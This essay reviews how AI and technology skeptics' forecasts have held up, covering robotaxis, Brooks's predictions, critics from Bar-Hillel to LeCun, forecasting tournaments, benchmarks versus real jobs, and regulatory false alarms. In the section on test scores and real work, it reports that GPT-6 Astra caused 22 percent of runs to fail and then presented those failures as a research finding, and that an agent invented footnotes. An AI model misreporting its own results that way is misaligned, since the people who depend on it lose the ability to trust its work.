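When a Waymo car requests help, remote staff look at images from its cameras and answer a question or suggest a path, but they do not steer it. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. They could have been helping at most about 2 percent of the fleet at once, so they were not secretly driving it. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

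This arrangement works best when problems arise one at a time. On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that the staff fell behind and waiting cars blocked intersections. *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*, an earlier reply to Brooks, had argued that better cameras might solve the problem of reading traffic lights because a good self-driving car knows exactly where each light is, but that knowledge is much less useful when the lights are off.

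Amazon's Zoox is a distant second in the United States, with small service areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin without an employee in the car, but Brooks wrote that summer that its taxis still had either a person in front or a car following behind.

The strongest competition is in China. Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, had more than 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and planned to have over 3,000 by the end of 2026.

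### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, started by observing that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after someone has shown that it works. The table lists his main forecasts about self-driving cars.

| Forecast | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | Not before 2021 | Right, and none exists |
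| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Right |
| Driverless package delivery in part of a major city | Not before 2023 | Right |
| Profitable garage where cars park themselves | Not before 2023 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Very probably right |
| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Disputed |
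| City district closed to human drivers | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date almost certainly right, second in doubt |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | Not before 2035 | Open |

Waymo has grown faster in 2026 than Brooks expected. In January he thought it had a good chance of reaching ten cities by the end of the year, and it had passed that number by September. It would still have to add about 36 more cities in 2027 to reach 50 and prove him wrong.

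Brooks (2023) counted 14 dates as exactly right and one as too pessimistic. The first date that proved too optimistic also came that year. The January 2026 scorecard gives no totals. In his closing review that summer, Brooks ruled on seven more dates before they arrived, six of them in his favor, and left 19 open, including five marked "not in my lifetime". The review's tables contain 53 dates across cars, AI and spaceflight, so 34 are now settled.

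For 25 of those 34 dates, Brooks predicted that something would not happen before a certain year. Such predictions are safer, and they include all ten of his settled dates about cars. Someone who always answered "no" would have done just as well on those ten, so they show that Brooks was a better guide than the executives but not that he could tell which car projects would succeed. For the other nine dates, he predicted that something would happen by a certain year, and he was too optimistic on at least three. For example, he expected two American companies to have launched people into orbit by 2022, but Boeing did not do so until 2024.

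Brooks is open about what he failed to foresee. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his forecasts. Eight years later the total was 582, growth he calls phenomenal. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from already published research. He was right about the timing but had no idea that it would be large language models. He also nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left that prediction out because he knew nothing about how people priced it.

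In March 2025 he added five forecasts that run to January 1, 2036:

- The successful quantum computers will simulate physical systems directly and will matter mostly in physics and materials research.
- Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and how often people have to intervene will determine their profits.
- Robot hands in actual use will still be "pathetic" next to human ones, and walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless someone invents new mechanical systems.
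- Researchers will try many alternatives to today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner will emerge.
- Useful language models will need to show which data led to their answers and will need other mechanisms to keep them under control.

Brooks's forecast about cars is the easiest to score because it names companies. He will have been wrong if Tesla runs a large driverless service in 2035. His forecast that uses the word "pathetic" is much harder to score.

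The main objection to his record concerns the taxis he did not expect before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but said it did not count because people sometimes help the cars. He had already written in January 2019, long before Waymo carried passengers in San Francisco, that "driverless" meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", so he did not invent this condition to save the forecast.

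But Waymo's remote staff advise the car and do not operate it. The engineering society SAE, whose levels of automation Brooks uses, allows this kind of advice at Level 4, where a car drives itself under certain conditions. Most passengers would also call a taxi with an empty driver's seat driverless. Brooks also defends his forecast by arguing that Waymo does not take people to arbitrary places. It rarely drops him at his own house, and in the summer of 2026 it left him somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. That may make the forecast correct on the strictest reading, but a neutral judge would probably mark it wrong.

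His definition is more useful for judging the business than the technology. If the cars often need help, the company must pay for staff that an ordinary taxi firm does not need, which reduces the savings from not having drivers.

### How long the skeptics were right

Some skeptics doubted only when self-driving cars would arrive. Cringely (2019), in *prediction 4 self driving cars wont happen this year*, was right that no one would sell one in 2019, though Waymo gave a few rides that year with nobody at the wheel. Anyone who rejected the promises for 2017 to 2021 was right about nearly all of them, and the promises about huge fleets remain unfulfilled.

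Claims that computers could not drive at all did much worse. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine finding rules that could reproduce what a driver does when turning left across traffic. Six years later, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with people aboard to take over when necessary.

Other skeptics treated a real failure as conclusive. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a January 2024 column in the Los Angeles Times, described skeptics as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets, although California had suspended only Cruise. Waymo kept driving and opened its San Francisco service to everyone that June.

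The prediction "not for decades" was wrong for taxis in mapped parts of large cities, but it may still prove right for cars that can drive anywhere. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2016 that cars able to drive in every situation would not arrive until 2075. No company sells one today. Snow is one of the next tests. In January 2026 Brooks found no promise from Waymo about cities that regularly get heavy snow, and Waymo's service in Denver is now entering its first winter.

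Skeptics who doubted that self-driving cars would become widespread have been right the longest. Waymo has roughly one car for every 80,000 registered vehicles in the United States. Rare failures only partly explain this, because a company must also build the cars, open depots, hire support staff and persuade each city to accept them. The argument from rare failures predicted the delay well but was a poor guide to whether a service could start. Waymo could start with many rare problems unsolved, as long as its cars could usually stop safely and request help.

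## Arguments about what AI cannot do

Besides doubting that computers could drive, critics of artificial intelligence have argued since 1960 that certain kinds of machines can never understand language or use common sense, that progress will stop unless researchers change their methods, and that high test scores do not show that a system can do real work. These critics usually started from a real weakness in the systems of their day. The accuracy of their forecasts depended largely on whether all machines shared that weakness or only the ones they had examined.

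### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951. By 1960 he had concluded that no computer working alone would ever translate as well as a good human translator. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he gave the example of a boy who finds his lost toy box, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." People easily understand that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. The dictionary lists both meanings and the grammar allows both, so a translator can choose between them only by knowing the sizes of the objects.

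Bar-Hillel wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose correctly. He considered giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical" because people know endlessly many facts and can work out more when they need them. He still expected machines to produce useful rough drafts for people to correct.

His forecast held for more than half a century. In 1966 a US government committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future, and funding collapsed. In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque and two colleagues proposed a test of the same ability. One question states that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big" and asks what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. In the first competition, in 2016, the best program got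 58 percent right, compared with about 45 percent for guessing. By 2019 several programs were scoring above 90 percent.

Those programs were language models, neural networks that learn to predict words in enormous collections of text. A neural network is a large formula whose numbers a computer adjusts until the output matches the examples. Nobody typed in the sizes of boxes and pens, but a network that has picked up such facts predicts text better, so training tends to produce networks that have them. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine, and so he mistook a limit of one kind of program for a limit of all programs.

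### Dreyfus on rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly that computers could not gain common sense by storing facts as symbols and applying explicit rules to them, the method most AI researchers then used. He made this case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. A person crossing a room ignores nearly everything in it and notices what matters. Dreyfus argued that a program would need a rule for deciding which facts matter, but whether that rule applies depends on the situation, so it would need another rule to apply the first, and so on without end. He thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and practiced skills make some things stand out without any rule.

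He expected programs to do well at simple games and calculations, to have more trouble with chess, and to fail at translating ordinary language and recognizing varied or distorted patterns.

The optimists Dreyfus attacked were badly wrong about dates. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. Dreyfus's opponents were delighted when he lost to an MIT chess program in 1967, but his 1965 paper had only described how badly existing programs played. His forecast about pattern recognition held until about 2012, when a neural network got 15 percent of the images wrong in a leading contest, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. His doubts about ordinary language held for roughly 50 years.

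Neural networks avoided the regress by using examples to learn which features matter, so nobody had to write the endless rules. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that networks escaped his objection to rules, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they had humanlike bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they can answer most everyday questions sensibly.

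Dreyfus's criticism of the older method has held up much better. In 1984 the staff of the Cyc project began entering common-sense facts by hand, but decades of this work did not produce a program with general common sense. Physical skills also remain difficult, as Brooks's remark about the missing care robots shows. Dreyfus may therefore have been right that a body matters for some kinds of competence.

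### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed AI for the UK's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. He thought researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has to consider *b*ᵈ sequences. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each player gives 35⁸ sequences, or about 2.25 trillion. Looking one more move ahead for each player multiplies that number by 1,225.

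Lighthill concluded that methods which worked on toy problems would fail on real ones unless people built in detailed knowledge of each subject. He expected specialized automation to do well, but in a televised debate he called the general-purpose robot "a mirage". The British government then ended its support for AI research at most universities.

His arithmetic is correct for a program that examines every sequence. But a chess program can abandon a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than one it has already examined. In the best case, this shortcut reduces the number of sequences from *b*ᵈ to about 2*b*^(*d*/2), or from 2.25 trillion to 3 million in the example. Programmers already knew the shortcut in 1973. IBM's Deep Blue used it, along with hardware that examined about 200 million positions per second, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

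Deep Blue still relied on knowledge that chess experts had built in, as Lighthill would have expected. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It beat a leading chess program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, because its neural network had learned which moves were worth examining. Lighthill's claim that people would have to supply the knowledge had held for 44 years. But exhaustive search is still as hopeless as he said, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose robot that can do ordinary housework reliably.

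### Predictions that progress would stop

Most recent critics accept that neural networks can do impressive things but argue that the current approach is close to its limit. Their argument has a real basis in a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times as much computing reduces the error by only about 11 percent, and halving the error would take about a million times as much. A company that relied only on adding computing would eventually run out of money or training text.

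The formula does not show that useful progress will stop, because a small drop in prediction error can mean a large gain on a particular task. Researchers can also change their methods. Since 2024, companies have trained models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, and have let them work through a problem at length before answering.

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun are the best-known critics of the current approach to AI. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks.

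| Who and when | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, January 2018 | To reach artificial general intelligence, "deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques" | Disputed |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2024 | By the end of 2024, "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)" | Right about GPT-5, probably wrong about the advance |
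| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years, "nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" | Open until January 2030 |

Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an article in the magazine Nautilus, gave no date for the claim in its title, but the claim described the present, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than nine months later.

The 2024 claim came from a list of short-term predictions, most of which came true. Marcus expected several companies to match GPT-4, and they did. He also expected no one to find a reliable way to stop models from stating falsehoods as fact, and none was found. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. But in December 2024 it announced a model, o3, that raised the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, from 2 percent to about 25 percent, according to Epoch AI, a research group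 that tracks AI progress. That looks like a massive advance in at least one field. Marcus did better with specific forecasts for the next nine months than with his general thesis about a wall.

The 2018 claim is hard to score. Leading systems now run code, search the web and use other conventional software, and in 2025 Marcus argued that such combinations vindicated him. He has a point, but he had wanted designs that combined networks with older, rule-based methods, and today's networks learn to use these tools largely through more training. A claim that present methods need "other techniques" is also unlikely to be proved wrong, because methods in a young field keep changing.

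LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he predicted that people would stop using language models. He added "at least not as the central component of an AI system", so his prediction would still hold if people used them in a smaller role. So far they remain central to the leading systems. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company to develop an alternative, so he has a stake in being right.

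One of LeCun's earlier examples has already failed. In a January 2022 podcast, he said that if someone pushes a table, an object on it will move too, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this because no text explains it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Like Bar-Hillel, LeCun underestimated how much a machine could learn about the physical world from text.

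Critics have also made accurate observations that soon went out of date. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He took this as a sign that machines were a long way from writing AI systems better than people do. By the end of 2025, the best model could fix 80.9 percent of the real software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test. Brooks's observation was probably accurate in 2017, but it was little help in predicting how long programs would lag behind students.

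### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Marcus, LeCun and Brooks chose their own claims, whereas participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to give probabilities for the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked through four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

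By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including some on AI, climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probabilities that each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
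|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. If all four rows are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters have a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts about 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. But the four outcomes were not independent, because the same rapid progress in language models lay behind all of them, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four.

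The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tons that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The difference between AI and climate technology fits the pattern in learning rates, since a company can copy better software immediately but has to build each hydrogen or carbon-capture plant separately. The tournament did not test that explanation.

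Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have put them around the third percentile of participants.

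Yet individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the formulas. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend formula. A skeptic who always predicted no change would therefore have done well across the whole set of questions but been badly wrong about AI.

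The organizers also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament has not shown that people who thought human extinction likely were better forecasters than those who thought it very unlikely, or the reverse. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

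Forecasters in other contests also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. Their median forecast for MATH was 12.7 percent, but the actual score was 50.3 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest, and that experts underestimated it even more. In the tournament, however, the experts came closer than the superforecasters, so it is unclear which group forecasts AI progress better.

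Forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions from a set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and the errors roughly canceled out. Prieto warns that some of these measures had little to do with AI. For example, the computing questions covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

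### Forecasts for 2025

People with more recent information did better when forecasting over a shorter period. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so few were skeptical about what AI could do.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
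|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
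| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because two errors partly canceled out. The median was well below the eventual result until o3 appeared and slightly above it afterward. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. As in the tournament, neither side of the larger dispute was clearly more accurate in the short run.

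Revenue surprised the forecasters most, partly because the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date. Actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold, so even enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for AI in 2025.

### Test scores and real work

The third argument is that a high score on a test does not show that a machine can do a job. Researchers need tests that a computer can grade quickly, which favors short problems with clear answers. In a job, people also have to find out what the problem is, gather information from colleagues and decide when the work is good enough. Longer tasks give errors more chances to accumulate. An AI system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time, assuming its errors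 are independent and it never corrects one.

People who make this argument can no longer rely on the tests staying hard. In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics test, was about 5 percent. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, came out in March 2026, when leading models scored below 1 percent and people could solve every game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, according to Latent Space. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-3, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the game levels.

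Scores can depend on who runs the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 25 percent on FrontierMath in the company's own tests, but the highest score Epoch AI recorded for the model was about 18.7 percent.

Epoch AI used its own staff's jobs to test the link between scores and work. In a first, informal test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks in February, and they failed all three. One agent built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers on it were wrong. A draft article had so many small errors that Ho would have preferred to start again. Another agent invented footnotes while copying an article to a website.

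Epoch then ran a more systematic test, giving six models one attempt each at 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had the context a new employee would have but no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

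*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November on the work of Epoch's staff. None met the standard for an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even a top benchmark score did not mean that a model could do the job.

The result that no model passes depends partly on which tasks are included and how high the standard is. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and the staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it until few tasks are left. The tasks also come from a single research group with high standards, and work that falls short of those standards can still save an employee time.

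Older tests on freelance work support the same conclusion. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects from freelance platforms. The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5 percent in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Neither figure covers the models released in fall 2026.

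Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, considers the newest models close to general intelligence but uneven. His standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) is performing as well as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, and that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts.

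The gap between tests and jobs is real, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it part of a wider case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*. But the gap does not show how long any particular task will stay out of reach. In February, Epoch AI's Ho gave even odds that AI would manage the web page by late 2027, the copying by mid-2028 and the article by about the start of 2029. Ho did not expect to lose his job as soon as that happened, because he would move to work that AI still did badly. For example, if a model wrote better podcast questions than the staff did, they would still have to think of good follow-up questions during the recording.

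## Skepticism about danger: how often warnings were false alarms

Judging whether a technology is dangerous takes different knowledge from judging whether it will work. The career of the American engineer Thomas Midgley shows the difference. In the 1920s he found that a lead compound stopped gasoline engines from knocking, and he later led the work on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Both products worked as he had promised.

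Leaded gasoline and CFCs also did great harm. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* notes that senior public health scientists warned about leaded gasoline in 1925, but the industry kept a virtual monopoly on research into it until the 1970s. Lead from exhaust damaged children's brains for decades. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a CFC and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. He was right on both points, but CFCs destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which nobody realized until 1974. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether a refrigerant cools, but discovering whether it does harm can take decades and requires someone to think of looking in the right place.

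If skeptics are right that a machine cannot be built, it cannot hurt anyone, and warnings about its dangers are false alarms. Richard Smalley used this argument to reassure children about self-copying robots. The argument no longer applies once a technology works.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of danger that later evidence shows was unfounded. Critics of regulation often say governments act on too many of them. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked the critics' examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases of allegedly needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner presented the study again for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

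Only four cases qualified as a "regulatory false positive", which had to meet two conditions. First, the authorities must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Second, later evidence must have given "high confidence", defined as 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
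| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a danger | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No authority acted on the warning | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The critic overlooked another danger from the same source | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Removing one danger would create another | Nitrites in meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
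| False positive | 4 | Both conditions hold | Saccharin |

Two of the four false positives were fears about products of technology. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not affect people in the same way. US regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In 1968 they withdrew approval for irradiated canned bacon after studies found harm in animals that ate irradiated food. The World Health Organization declared irradiated food safe in 1981.

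The other two were fears about nature. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a disease, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest again. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The last case, swine flu, was the most expensive. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, and one of them died. A major epidemic had followed every previous new strain, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine before the program stopped in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times more common among vaccinated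 people than among others.

The decision may still have been reasonable. The program had a budget of $135 million, while the 1957 flu pandemic had caused about 70,000 deaths and $7 billion in losses in the United States. Counting only money, vaccination was worth its budget if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 2 percent, or 4 percent if the vaccine would prevent only half the losses. Side effects and lawsuits would raise these thresholds somewhat. A risk skeptic who put the chance at 10 percent would have been right to expect no pandemic but, on these figures, wrong to oppose all preparation. The doubters had a better argument about timing. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

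### Why four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". Their definition makes that result likely because it excludes false warnings that regulators did not act on. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Large studies found no link, and ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support in 2004. By then, vaccination rates in the United Kingdom had fallen. This was a harmful false alarm by any ordinary standard, but it does not count among the four because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

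Not all 11 unregulated alarms were false, since one concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. Counting all 11 as false alarms would raise the total from 4 to 15, and adding the 32 unsettled warnings would raise it to 47, more than half the list. The evidence on some unsettled warnings has become clearer since 2013. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization found in 2024 that mobile phone use was not associated with brain cancer, even after ten years or more. The evidence for other warnings has grown stronger or was already fairly strong. Hansen and Tickner list the human form of mad cow disease as unsettled, although most scientists accept that people caught it from infected beef.

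The "real risk" label is also open to dispute. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original study applied it to many highly uncertain risks, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner's list counts monosodium glutamate, a flavor enhancer, as a real risk, though the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe. Acid rain is a more mixed case. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 US government assessment found damage to sensitive forests, especially high-elevation spruce and fir in the East, but no known harm to most others.

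Some critics thought the fear of nuclear accidents was excessive. Hansen and Tickner respond by pointing to radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. Waste is a danger, but cost is a separate objection, because a safe power station can still be too expensive.

The biggest problem with the list is that it includes only warnings that someone had already called needless. Four publications supplied most of the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner cite one of them, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for 28 cases. It came from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group that often disputes health warnings. Critics had no reason to list warnings that everyone accepts, such as those about asbestos in factories, or small scares that everyone has forgotten. Nobody knows how many of either kind there were, so the list cannot give a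 base rate of false alarms for warnings in general.

The claim that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that governments ignored has the same problem. Only five of the 34 case studies in the European Environment Agency's two volumes on early warnings describe precautionary action. The editors were mostly collecting cases in which governments had acted too late, just as the critics were collecting cases of overreaction.

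The study is better evidence about the critics. Hansen and Tickner found that 28 of the 88 supposedly needless warnings, including those about global warming and damage to the ozone layer, were about real dangers. Even if Cox is right about some of them, people often cite past false alarms without checking that they were false.

### Mazur's 31 warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided part of this problem by using a list that someone else had made for another purpose. Edward Lawless's 1977 book described public controversies about technology. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur took 31 of Lawless's cases, all from 1948 to 1971, and judged each health warning by what scientists learned in the following decades. He found that 18 warnings were true and 13 were false, according to a review of his book in *Resources*.

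A risk skeptic who had dismissed all 31 warnings would have been right 42 percent of the time, and someone who had believed them all, 58 percent. With so few cases, the true share of false alarms could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-fifths, even if the cases were a random sample. Lawless instead picked warnings that had become public controversies, so his book leaves out warnings that nobody noticed, whether true or false.

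Mazur's verdicts are also open to argument. In 1959, the US government warned that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Mazur counts this as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner call it unsettled. They also classify mercury in fish as a real risk, and cite Mazur as a source for the claim that regulating it was needless. Some of the gap between 13 in 31 and 4 in 88 therefore comes from differences in the judges' standards.

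Mazur mainly wanted to know whether people at the time could have told true warnings from false ones. He found that a warning was more likely to be true if it came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than if it came from a government official or a citizens' group. A warning was also more likely to be true if the news was not already full of other health scares when it appeared. The amount and tone of news coverage were unrelated to whether a warning was true, and warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were true about as often as the rest.

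These signs are plausible, but a pattern in 31 cases can easily arise by chance, so it needs testing on other warnings. Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, which warned about the insecticide DDT, is a famous exception. Carson was a writer with some scientific training who did not work at a research institution, and her readers remembered recent scares, including the one over cranberries and the true alarm over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Both of Mazur's signs suggested a false alarm, but DDT did serious damage to wildlife.

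### When people act on a warning

Most warnings are conditional predictions that something bad will happen unless people act. If people do act and nothing bad happens, the precautions may have prevented real harm, or there may never have been any danger. That outcome is about equally likely in both cases, so it is hardly evidence for either. Better evidence comes from damage that began before anyone acted, from tests of what would have happened without the precautions, and from places that took fewer precautions.

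The first two kinds of evidence exist for CFCs. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed to limit the chemicals. Researchers later simulated a world without limits, in which emissions kept growing by 3 percent a year, as they had before regulation. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *The World We Avoided by Protecting the Ozone Layer*, the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and nearly two-thirds by 2065, when the sun in Washington, D.C., could burn skin in five minutes.

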